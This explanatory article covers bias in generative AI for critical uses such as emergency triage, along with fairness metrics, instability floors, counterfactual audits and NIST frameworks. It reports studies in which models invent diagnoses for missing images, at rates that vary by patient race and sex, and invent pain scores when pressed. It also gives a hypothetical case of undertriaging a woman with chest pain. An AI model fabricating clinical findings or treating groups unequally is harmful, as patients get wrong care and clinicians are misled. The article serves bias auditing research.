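# Bias in generative AI outputs as a safety and reliability problem in critical applications

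## What a biased output is and how it can cause harm

A generative AI system is biased when its outputs differ systematically between groups of people in ways that the facts of the case do not justify. These systems write text or make images on request. Organisations use them, or researchers test them, to sort emergency patients by urgency, recommend treatment, rank job applicants, assess loans, advise police dispatchers and produce medical images.

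How much a biased output matters depends on its use. A critical application is a use in which a wrong output can damage someone's health or deprive them of liberty, income or essential services. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) sorted nine uses of language models in *HALF* by how badly a biased output could hurt someone. They put medical decision support, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health assessment in the severe tier, and gave them three times the weight of chatbots and news summaries. They concede that the sorting is subjective. For instance, they put translation in the middle tier but would move medical translation to the severe tier.

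The problem is older than generative AI. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. This happened because the program predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and the program scored them as healthier than they were. The study estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Statisticians call this problem label bias, which means that a program learns to predict a poor substitute for the quantity that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later reanalysis of the case, recommends predicting medical need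 more directly, which improves accuracy as well as equity.

That program gave each patient one number, which researchers could compare with the patient's actual illnesses. Generative systems seldom produce output that is so easy to check.

### Language models and image generators

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build a language model by first exposing it to billions or trillions of examples, then refining it with further examples and with feedback that rewards desirable answers. To write text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The habits of the people who wrote the training text, including their prejudices, can shape those probabilities.

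A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In training, developers add noise to real pictures and the model learns to remove it. A written description usually guides the process. The description "a surgeon at work" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, so the model fills them in with whatever its training has made likely.

Free text is harder to check for bias than a score because it has no single value to compare. Two answers can recommend the same painkiller while one also suggests an ECG and the other offers reassurance, so an auditor must first decide which differences matter. Random sampling can also produce a different answer to the same request on each run, so one unequal pair of answers proves little. A good result on one task is also weak evidence about another. Mekky and colleagues scored models for fairness from 0 (least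 fair) to 1 (fairest), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on a mental health dataset.

### Biased output and justified difference

Some differences between groups in a model's outputs are correct. For example, a man and a woman, both 28, may each have sudden pain low on one side of the abdomen. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) advises evaluating patients with ovaries for a twisted ovary and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can rupture and bleed. The man can have neither condition, so a model is justified in rating the woman's pain as more urgent on this basis. A model is also justified in rating a man's testicular pain as more urgent because he may lose a twisted testicle if it isn't treated in time.

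Auditors therefore have to remove such cases before comparing the sexes. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of five language models in emergency triage, excluded obstetric cases from the start and left 22 other sex-linked cases out of its paired comparisons.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that "to discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly. They reviewed 37 sets of test questions for bias in language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored sex and race altogether would pass those tests but fail some of the questions that Wang and colleagues wrote, such as whether a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews (under US law it may). *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) treats consistency regardless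 of identity and recognition of meaningful differences as complementary demands.

Ignoring real differences between groups also causes errors, so identical outputs do not prove that a model is fair. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War with diverse ethnicities, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure variety and had not foreseen such requests. A triage model that assessed all abdominal pain as though the patient were male would give both sexes the same answers but miss ectopic pregnancies.

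The definition of bias covers outputs that disadvantage or favour women or men, a minority or a majority. The 2025 report cites studies of job screening and news writing in which models often favoured White female names over Black female names, and others in which Hispanic or Black men fared worst. One of the five models that Young and Matthews tested on triage was slightly biased against men. Auditors who check only for bias against the group they expect to be disadvantaged will miss such cases.

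### A patient with chest pain

A hypothetical 54-year-old patient walks into a crowded emergency department with nausea, sweating and chest tightness that began forty minutes ago. The patient smokes and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Their pulse is 96 beats a minute, their breathing rate is 18 breaths a minute and their oxygen saturation is 97%. A nurse enters this information into a system that uses a language model to propose a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level urgency scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). According to the Emergency Nurses Association, 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

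The scale works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention at once? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or imaging, will the patient need? Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4 and none gives level 5.
4. Do the vital signs call for a more urgent level after all?

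Suppose the note describes a man. The model answers no to the first question and yes to the second, because the pain may come from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The handbook lists this presentation as an example of ESI 2. The nurse alerts the treatment area, and the patient goes to the front of the queue.

Now suppose the note describes a woman but is otherwise identical. The model's text attributes the tightness and sweating to anxiety, and its answer to the second question changes to no. It then counts blood tests and a heart tracing as the resources she needs and assigns ESI 3. The fourth question doesn't raise her priority, and she goes to the waiting room, because her readings don't cross any of the adult warning thresholds, which are a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

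This is undertriage, meaning the patient gets a lower urgency level than the condition warrants. Comparing the two answers shows only that they differ; we need the handbook's criterion to tell that the woman's answer is wrong. If the case had warranted ESI 3, the man's answer would be wrong instead, and other patients would wait longer behind him.

The woman's symptoms, smoking and blood pressure give ample reason to suspect a coronary syndrome, which is the criterion for ESI 2. Heart attacks are more common among men of that age, which can justify the model giving her a somewhat lower probability of one, but not a less urgent level. The Emergency Nurses Association tells triage nurses to pay close attention to female patients, since cardiac events do not always bring the classic chest pain.

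The harm from the wait depends on the department, because ESI sets no time limits. She may wait a few minutes on a quiet night or hours on a busy one. If an artery is blocked, heart muscle dies during the wait, and her heart may fall into a fatal rhythm while she is unmonitored. A department that records a heart tracing within ten minutes for everyone with chest pain may catch the mistake, since an abnormal tracing moves her to ESI 2, but a first tracing can look normal during a heart attack.

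Nurses make this mistake too. The handbook cites research on inaccurate triage of women with chest pain, and studies in which nurses assigned the correct ESI level only 59% of the time. A hospital considering a model should compare it with its own staff rather than expect flawless triage from either.

### Four routes from output to harm

A biased output, such as an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) score of 3 for a patient who should have been triaged as more urgent, causes harm only when it affects what happens next. The most direct harm occurs when software places the patient in the queue, or rejects a job application, without anyone reviewing the case first. Every biased output then becomes a biased decision. The person affected may never learn that a different name or sex would have changed the result.

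More often the model advises a person, such as the triage nurse, who sees the proposed level and can overrule it. The harm then depends on how often people follow bad advice, which experiments with human decision-makers have measured. The nurse's review protects the patient only if the nurse judges the case independently, which a fluent paragraph about anxiety can make harder than a bare number would.

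A model can also cause harm without recommending anything, through a biased summary that others rely on. Suppose it condenses the woman's notes for the next doctor, keeping "anxious" but dropping "sweating". Even if the doctor reasons correctly, they are working from a distorted record. Such omissions are hard to notice because finding them requires checking the full notes, which the summary was meant to save the doctor from reading. Patients read AI-generated material too. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) writes in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that many patient portals now show AI-generated summaries and risk scores as a normal part of care, and that patients rarely get help understanding them.

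Biased images can cause harm when they are used as evidence or as training data. An investigator might turn a witness's vague description into a realistic face, with details that the witness never gave. A laboratory short of photographs might generate pictures of skin disease to train a diagnostic program. If the generator draws the disease mostly on light skin, the program learns less about dark skin, and nothing in its later errors shows that the generated pictures caused them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how a model's outputs can be more biased than its training data, and how biases can reinforce one another when one system's outputs become another's inputs.

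Shared use multiplies the harm along each route. A prejudiced nurse affects the patients of one shift, and a patient who goes to another hospital meets a different nurse. But many companies' products can use the same language model, so a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same error again. According to the handbook, there were more than 143 million US emergency visits in 2018, and 5–10% of visits are for chest pain, which makes at least seven million. If half of those patients were women and every department used the same model, one extra undertriage per hundred women would affect about 35,000 patients a year. Sharing also has an advantage, since an auditor who finds a fault once can have it corrected everywhere.

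### Measuring the difference

Auditors use several measures of bias, each of which tests for something different. Suppose a model triages 100 men and 100 women with chest pain, and an expert panel later determines who needed ESI 2. All the numbers are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Needed ESI 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Received ESI 2 | 45 | 35 |
| Needed and received ESI 2 | 36 | 28 |

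The simplest measure is the difference in selection rates. A selection rate is the number of people in a group who get a given result, divided by the size of the group:

difference in selection rates = 45/100 − 35/100 = 10 percentage points

Researchers call this kind of fairness demographic parity, and it means a difference of zero. The difference is simple to calculate because it does not depend on who was really ill, but this also makes it easy to misread. If more of the men had needed urgent care, a gap of ten points could have been correct.

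Equal error rates take need into account. The miss rate is the number of urgent patients whom the model failed to mark as urgent, divided by all urgent patients:

miss rate = 4/40 = 10% for men, 12/40 = 30% for women

The false alarm rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom the model marked as urgent. Here it is 9/60, or 15%, for men and 7/60, or about 12%, for women. The standard called equalized odds requires the miss rate and the false alarm rate each to match across groups. In this example, the miss rates are far better evidence of the danger than the selection rates, because they show that the model misses urgent women three times as often as urgent men.

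Calibration within groups applies to models that state a risk. Of all the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk of a heart attack, about 20% should turn out to have one, and this should hold for men and for women separately:

observed share with the outcome, among group members with score *s* ≈ *s*

If 20% of men and 30% of women with the same risk score have heart attacks, the score understates women's risk relative to men's. Obermeyer and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind when they compared patients' risk scores with how ill they were. An audit's result depends on which outcome the auditor chooses, because a score can predict cost well and illness badly.

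The flip rate comes from a counterfactual audit, a test that gives a model the same case twice and changes only a detail about the person, such as sex or name:

flip rate = pairs in which the decision changed ÷ all pairs

If the 200 patients go through the model again with their sex switched and 30 of them receive a different level, the flip rate is 30/200, or 15%. The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. If the female version gets the less urgent level in 22 of those pairs and the male version in 8, the model has a directional bias against women. A split of 15 to 15 would point to erratic answers that burden both sexes equally. Random sampling would cause some flips even if the patient's sex stayed the same, so the rate should be compared with the flip rate when the same cases are rerun unchanged. A model can also pass on one measure of bias and fail on another.

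### Discrimination or safety failure

Researchers and governments disagree about what kind of problem biased output is. Some see it as a matter of discrimination and justice. On this view, part of the wrong done to the woman with chest pain is that she waited because of her sex, and that her wait continues a long history of doctors taking women's symptoms less seriously. Silva and Oduro (2026) take this side in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that the field of AI safety has defined its subject in a way that excludes racial harm. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and found that 8 of the 2,182 on safety mentioned race. They also observe that most developers' frameworks for dangerous capabilities have triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discriminatory harm. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework requires an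 ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

The count of papers calls for some caution because the coding rules made a small overlap between ethics and safety likely. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the instructions assigned research on discrimination to ethics and research on misuse, misalignment and catastrophic risk to safety. The evidence from the frameworks is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on that coding.

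On the other view, a biased output is a safety and reliability failure, like a faulty sensor that reads low for some patients. The 2025 report took roughly this view. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), it listed bias among the risks from malfunctions, beside unreliability and loss of control. Official bodies have since moved away from bias. In February 2025 the British government stated that its AI Security Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025), and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to emerging risks and left bias out. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) oppose that kind of narrowing. They hold that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, so bias belongs there too, and that each effort should be judged on its merits. They also object to treating safety as a branch of engineering.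 *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* adds that reliability and safety are related but different. In the chest-pain case, for example, a model that gave every such woman ESI 3 would be perfectly consistent but dangerous.

Under the safety view, hospital staff decide before launch on the highest miss rate and the largest gap between groups that they will accept. They test the model with paired cases, log incidents, repeat the tests after every update and keep a way to switch the system off. Under the justice view, the hospital must first consider whether to use the system at all and who takes part in that decision. It must also give patients explanations they can understand and a way to contest results, and provide redress to anyone the system has harmed.

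The safety and justice views can conflict when a model helps everyone, but not equally. Suppose that nurses working alone miss 30% of urgent cases among women and 20% among men, and that with the model they miss 20% and 8%. Fewer patients of either sex are harmed, which on the safety view is a strong reason to use the model. But the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 12, and women's risk of being missed is now 2.5 times men's, up from 1.5 times. Withholding the model would leave more women undertriaged, so equality alone is a poor reason to refuse it. On the justice view, the hospital still owes women an explanation of the remaining gap and a plan to close it, even if the overall miss rate keeps falling.

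## How bias is told apart from random variation and other errors

When a model rates a woman with chest pain as less urgent (ESI 3) than an otherwise identical man (ESI 2), her sex may explain the difference. But the model might also have assigned her ESI 2 on the next run, or assigned both patients ESI 3 if the nurse had worded the note differently. The hospital can correct for random variation by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but if the model usually underrates women's chest pain, this will produce the wrong answer more consistently.

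### What each check can detect

Auditors can repeat the same prompt, compare outputs for different groups of people, or check outputs against the truth. The table shows what they would find for each kind of failure if it occurred alone. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is when the model states something with no basis in its input or in fact, such as reporting a normal heart tracing when none was taken.

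| Failure | Repeated runs | Comparison of groups | Check against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Answers change | Flips go both ways about equally often | Some runs are right and others wrong |
| Fabrication | Invented details may change or recur | Similar rates in each group | Details have no basis in the record |
| General inaccuracy | Often the same wrong answer | Similar error rates in each group | Many answers are wrong |
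| Poor calibration | Stated risks may hardly change | Stated risks are off by the same amount in each group | Stated risks do not match observed outcomes |
| Sensitivity to wording | Answers hold until the wording changes | Neutral rewording causes as many flips as a change of group | Right under one wording, wrong under another |
| Bias | The gap between groups remains after averaging many runs | One group fares worse | The facts do not justify the gap |

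Repeating a prompt is an easy way to test consistency because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it reveals little about the quality of the answers, since a model can be consistently wrong.

An auditor can compare groups by switching the sex on each note or by comparing error rates among real men and women, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model recognises heart attacks only from crushing chest pain, and more women than men arrive with nausea and breathlessness instead. Switching the sex on the notes doesn't change the model's answers, so the flip rate is zero. But the model misses a larger share of women's heart attacks, which the auditor can detect only with records of who turned out to be ill.

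Such records also distinguish bias from general inaccuracy and poor calibration. A model that misses 30% of urgent cases among both men and women is inaccurate but not biased. A model may also be poorly calibrated, predicting a 10% risk of a heart attack for patients of whom 20% later have one. If this happens for both sexes, the hospital can correct it with one adjustment for everybody, but if it happens only for women, the same adjustment would overstate men's risk.

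### The instability floor

Random variation is the hardest of these failures to separate from bias in a counterfactual audit, because both change the model's decisions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how much each contributes to these changes. They define the instability floor as the share of cases where the model's decision changes when the same prompt is run again. Their result applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send a patient to intensive care.

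Take a single case. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers yes when the note describes a man, and *q* the probability when it describes a woman. Two independent runs on the man's note disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, or the reverse:

floor for the man's note = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The floor for the woman's note is 2*q*(1 − *q*) by the same reasoning. A counterfactual audit instead runs each note once. The decision flips if the man gets yes and the woman no, or the reverse:

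expected flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

The average of the two floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting it from the expected flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*q* − *p*)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*q* − *p*)²

In an audit of many cases, each term is an average across cases. If sex has no effect, *p* equals *q* and the flip rate equals the floor. An unbiased model can therefore have a flip rate of 10% or 20% from random variation alone.

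The square creates the opposite problem, because it makes real effects look small. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability 0.5 for a man and 0.6 for a woman. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01:

expected flip rate = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50

A gap of ten percentage points in who gets a hospital bed adds one point to the flip rate.

Rare errors are harder still to see. Suppose the model sends an urgent patient to the waiting room with probability 0.02 for a man and 0.04 for a woman. The floors are 0.0392 and 0.0768, which average 0.058:

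expected flip rate = 0.058 + 0.0004 = 0.0584

The woman's risk is twice the man's, yet an auditor would expect 584 flips in 10,000 pairs, compared with 580 from random variation alone. Chance typically moves such a count by more than 20 in either direction. A flip rate no higher than the rate from random variation alone is therefore not evidence that a model treats the two groups alike.

The calculation also requires the floor for both versions of the note. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the man and 0.7 for the woman, the expected flip rate is 0.46. An auditor who reran only the man's note would find a floor of 0.48 and might conclude that changing the sex made the model slightly more consistent.

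### Counting the direction of the flips

The doubled risk becomes obvious when the auditor counts the flips in each direction. Only the woman goes to the waiting room in about 392 of the 10,000 pairs, and only the man does in about 192.

McNemar's test is a standard way to judge such a split. It sets aside the pairs in which both versions get the same decision. If the person's sex has no effect, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either version, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 about 1.6% of the time. The test needs only one run per version and no separate estimate of the floor, because random variation is equally likely in either direction.

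By the usual approximations, an auditor who uses the direction of the flips needs about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk at the 5% significance level. With only the total number of flips, the auditor would need about 2.7 million pairs, even if the floor were known exactly.

McNemar's test misses effects that cancel out. For example, a model might underrate chest pain in women and abdominal pain in men, and the flips would balance across the audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem. When they raised the probability of a yes by 0.10 in every case, the test detected the effect in 94% of simulated audits with 300 cases, but in only 15% of those with 50. When they raised it in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test found an effect in 5% of the audits with 300 cases. The flip rate was about 12% in both simulations.

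Auditors can partly guard against shifts in opposite directions cancelling out by choosing subgroups in advance, such as chest pain and abdominal pain, and testing each one separately. This requires more cases and a correction for the higher chance of a false positive. Auditors can also run each version of a case many times and estimate the shift for that case.

### How often models contradict themselves

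To measure the floor of random variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues built FairMedAgent, a test program that takes a model through an emergency visit. The model assigns an urgency level, orders tests, receives fixed results, reassesses the patient, prescribes and writes up the case. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each with identical prompts and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

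Their main model, which the software identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, contradicted itself in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate depended heavily on the decision:

| Decision | Share of comparisons that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Assign ESI 1 or 2 | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled substances | 17.9% |

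The overall figure would be a poor benchmark for any of these decisions, because a flip rate of 8% would be unremarkable for hospital admission but well above the floor for intensive care. The figure for controlled substances may be high partly because the prompt gave no criteria for when caution was appropriate. Without that decision, the overall floor falls to 6.8%. Most of the instability came from a few difficult judgments, and the model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

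Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither developer nor model size predicted it. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had the lowest and highest floors respectively. In 44% of comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent answers on whether a patient was urgent enough for ESI 1 or 2, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. If an auditor switched the patients' sex and 44% of those decisions changed, the auditor would learn almost nothing about bias, because the answers vary that much without the switch.

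These numbers are rough. With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the main model runs from 5.6% to 11.7%, and an earlier trial with four cases gave 13.6%. Four of the six models were small and ran on a laptop graphics card. The floor has to be measured separately for each system, and again whenever the provider may have changed the model.

An auditor could easily mistake random variation for bias, as a small pilot shows. The researchers ran four cases once with each of several patient descriptions, and compared the 24 decisions for each description with those for a privately insured White man. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed six of the 24 decisions, but repeating the original description word for word changed five. Some comparisons also mixed a change of patient with a change of prompt, because the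 model had declined one of the original requests and the researchers had sent it again with extra wording.

Other auditors have begun to check for instability before measuring bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) dropped one version of Google's MedGemma from its bias analysis because the model's predictions matched exactly across runs only 3.7% of the time. Several other models in that audit never varied under fixed settings. Young and Matthews report a noise floor of 0.4% in their triage audit, far below their flip rates, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) adopts the same baseline.

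### Reducing random variation

The most direct way to reduce the floor is to lower the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable word. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this setting removed all disagreement from three of the four models they ran on their own hardware and cut the floor of the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, from 23.8% to 2.7%.

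OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still gave inconsistent results in 2.3% of comparisons when the researchers ran it remotely through the provider Groq. Remote services process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change which word scores highest.

Testing at temperature 0 can also mismeasure bias in a system that people use at a higher temperature. If switching the patient's sex moves the probability of a yes from 0.49 to 0.51, a yes-or-no decision at temperature 0 flips every time. If the switch moves the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the decision never flips, although at ordinary settings one group would get a yes four times as often. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test at the settings the deployed system uses.

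Another option is majority voting, in which the hospital runs the model several times and takes the most common answer. Voting over five runs lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer but poorly when its answers are almost evenly split.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can shrink a gap between groups or widen it. If a model wrongly sends 2% of men and 4% of women who need urgent care to the waiting room, and its errors are independent from run to run, a vote over five runs reduces both figures to less than 0.1%. But if it admits men with probability 0.5 and women with probability 0.6, the vote leaves the men at 0.5 and raises the women to 0.68. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 18, even though the system has become more consistent.

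### Sensitivity to wording

A model that gives the same answer on identical runs may still change its answer after a trivial change to the prompt. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, so a different decision might result from the wording alone. An auditor therefore needs a second baseline that measures how often the decision changes when the prompt is reworded but the person and the facts stay the same.

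Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, compared the two baselines on 150 tasks unrelated to fairness, in which a model had to issue a correct command to another program. At temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks changed result at least once in ten identical runs, depending on the model. The researchers then made harmless edits, such as removing surplus spaces or putting a label around the request. Average scores barely changed, but some of the tasks that the models passed and failed were different.

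Chen and colleagues report that rewording prompts caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning them. That ratio appears to overstate the difference, because it compares the spread of results on single tasks with the spread of average scores, and averaging over 150 tasks greatly reduces the spread. For the smallest model, their figures imply that two wordings gave different results on about 1% to 3.5% of tasks, while two identical runs differed on at most 0.4%. Wording still mattered several times as much as chance for that model, and an audit that only repeated its prompts would have missed that effect.

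A fairness audit can use an irrelevant personal detail as a control. FairMedAgent includes a version of each note that gives the patient's eye colour and another that gives an invented nationality. If eye colour changes as many decisions as race does, the model may be reacting to any change in that sentence rather than to race. Later experiments on test design found that the choice of demographic cue, the format of the question and the order of a list can also change an audit's conclusion.

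### Fabrication that depends on the patient

Fabrication and bias are separate failures, but they can occur together. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested this by asking three models to diagnose medical images that did not exist. Each prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole. Some prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 11,700 requests.

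The image was missing, and the only correct response was to point that out. When the prompt asked about a skin mole and gave no personal details about the patient, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94 of 100 runs. It did so in five runs for a white woman of the same age and in none for a Black man or woman. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient. For chest X-rays, it invented them in 64% of runs for Black patients, 55% for white patients and 34% for patients described as "brown". For brain scans, the rate was highest for white patients. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented anything.

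Checking these diagnoses against the truth shows that all are fabricated, and comparing groups shows that the rate of fabrication depends on who the patient is. The choice of disease is harder to interpret. Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that GPT-5.4 often named for young Black patients, is more common among Black Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot distinguish prejudice from knowledge of how common each disease is. But knowing how common a disease is cannot justify diagnosing a patient without an image, or doing so more often for one group than another.

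Sensitivity to wording also makes bias harder to identify. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude stopped diagnosing melanoma in the older white man and declined in all 100 runs. An auditor who had tried only "lesion" would have judged Claude safe. In the same test with an older "brown" woman as the patient, GPT-5.4 hardly changed.

An auditor's findings also depend on which part of a response they check. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A doctor reading the explanation might notice the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field into the patient's record would pass on the fabricated diagnosis without the warning.

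Models can also fabricate information without detectable bias. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pressed models to rate a patient's pain from a transcript with no information about it. Four models produced scores often enough for a comparison, and their invented scores did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. Each model's comparison used between 18 and 46 pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even if there was no difference, a made-up pain score could lead a doctor to give any patient the wrong treatment.

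### When calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some gaps between groups remain even when a system has no random variation and auditors know every outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The proof helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used. ProPublica reporters had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups, meaning that a similar share of those labelled high risk reoffended.

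Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot satisfy both standards.

A yes-or-no flag is calibrated only if its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is the same in each group. Otherwise the flag would indicate a different level of risk depending on who received it. Suppose a model flags patients with a serious illness that affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and that its positive predictive value is 0.6 and its miss rate is 0.2 in both groups.

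| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Ill | 450 | 150 |
| Ill and flagged (80% of the ill) | 360 | 120 |
| All flagged patients (60% of them ill) | 600 | 200 |
| Healthy but flagged | 240 | 80 |
| All healthy patients | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| False alarm rate | 240/1,050 = 23% | 80/1,350 = 6% |

A healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm. The general formula is:

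false alarm rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here PPV is the positive predictive value. If PPV and the miss rate are the same in both groups but prevalence differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the model never raises a false alarm. The developers could reduce group A's false alarm rate to 6% and keep the miss rate at 20%, but then a flagged person would have an 85% chance of being ill in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

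Which standard matters more depends on how being flagged affects people. A false alarm in court can lead to a longer sentence. In triage, a false alarm moves a healthy patient up the queue and mostly harms the patients behind them, so a hospital has more reason to worry about unequal miss rates.

The result applies whenever someone turns a language model's text into a yes-or-no decision, such as urgent or not urgent. How the model reached its answer does not matter, because the formula uses only counts of people. If a condition is more common in one group, an auditor should expect some of these measures to differ between groups and decide in advance which to prioritize. Young and Matthews found a related split between measures in DeepSeek-V3.1, which undertriaged the female version of a case about twice as often as the male version, although its calibration hardly differed between the sexes.

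But the proof does not justify assigning a less urgent level to the woman with chest pain, and it does not apply to an invented diagnosis or a summary that leaves out a symptom.

The size of the gap also depends on how accurate the model is. If the model in the example improved to a positive predictive value of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false alarm rates would be about 4.5% and 1.2%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 3. The recorded prevalence may also be wrong, for instance if doctors have overlooked the illness in one group. A model can then look well calibrated against the records while understating that group's risk, which is another form of label bias.

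### How NIST classifies these failures

Many organisations sort such problems using voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "valid and reliable", "safe" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". The others concern security, transparency, explanation and privacy. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws them as the base for the other characteristics.

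Under this scheme, a high instability floor is a failure of reliability, and many wrong triage levels are a failure of validity. The system also fails on fairness if the errors fall mostly on women, and on safety if patients are harmed. One biased output can therefore count as several kinds of failure. The framework supports part of the safety view of bias, since a hospital cannot establish that a model is fair while its answers are erratic. It also supports part of the justice view, because a model can be valid and reliable on average and still fail one group.

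NIST's earlier report on bias, Special Publication 1270 of 2022, classifies bias by source. Systemic bias comes from institutions and their history, statistical and computational bias from data and methods, and human bias from the judgment of the people who build and use a system. The instability floor and McNemar's test help establish that a model's outputs are biased, but they don't identify the source. If a hospital finds that its model underrates women's chest pain, the cause might be decades of medical records with the same bias, too few female patients in the training data, or the developers' choice of what to reward.

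NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. *NIST AI 600-1*, a guide from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists twelve categories of risk in the profile, including "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". Homogenization means that outputs become too uniform. The summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* shows confabulation, NIST's word for fabrication, as a separate category.

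Separate categories help an organisation assign each problem to someone, but failures that involve more than one category can be missed. In Vohra's experiment, a team that measured only the overall rate of fabrication would have missed that Claude's invented melanomas were almost all for older white men, and a team that compared only patients with real images would have missed the fabrications entirely. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 framework for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for super intelligence.

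## Experiments that change only the patient

In a counterfactual audit in medicine, researchers give a model copies of a written case that differ only in a detail that signals the patient's demographic group. Records of real patients rarely allow this comparison, because a man and a woman who arrive with chest pain usually also differ in age, history and symptoms. But a written case leaves out the patient's appearance, breathing and manner, which triage nurses take into account.

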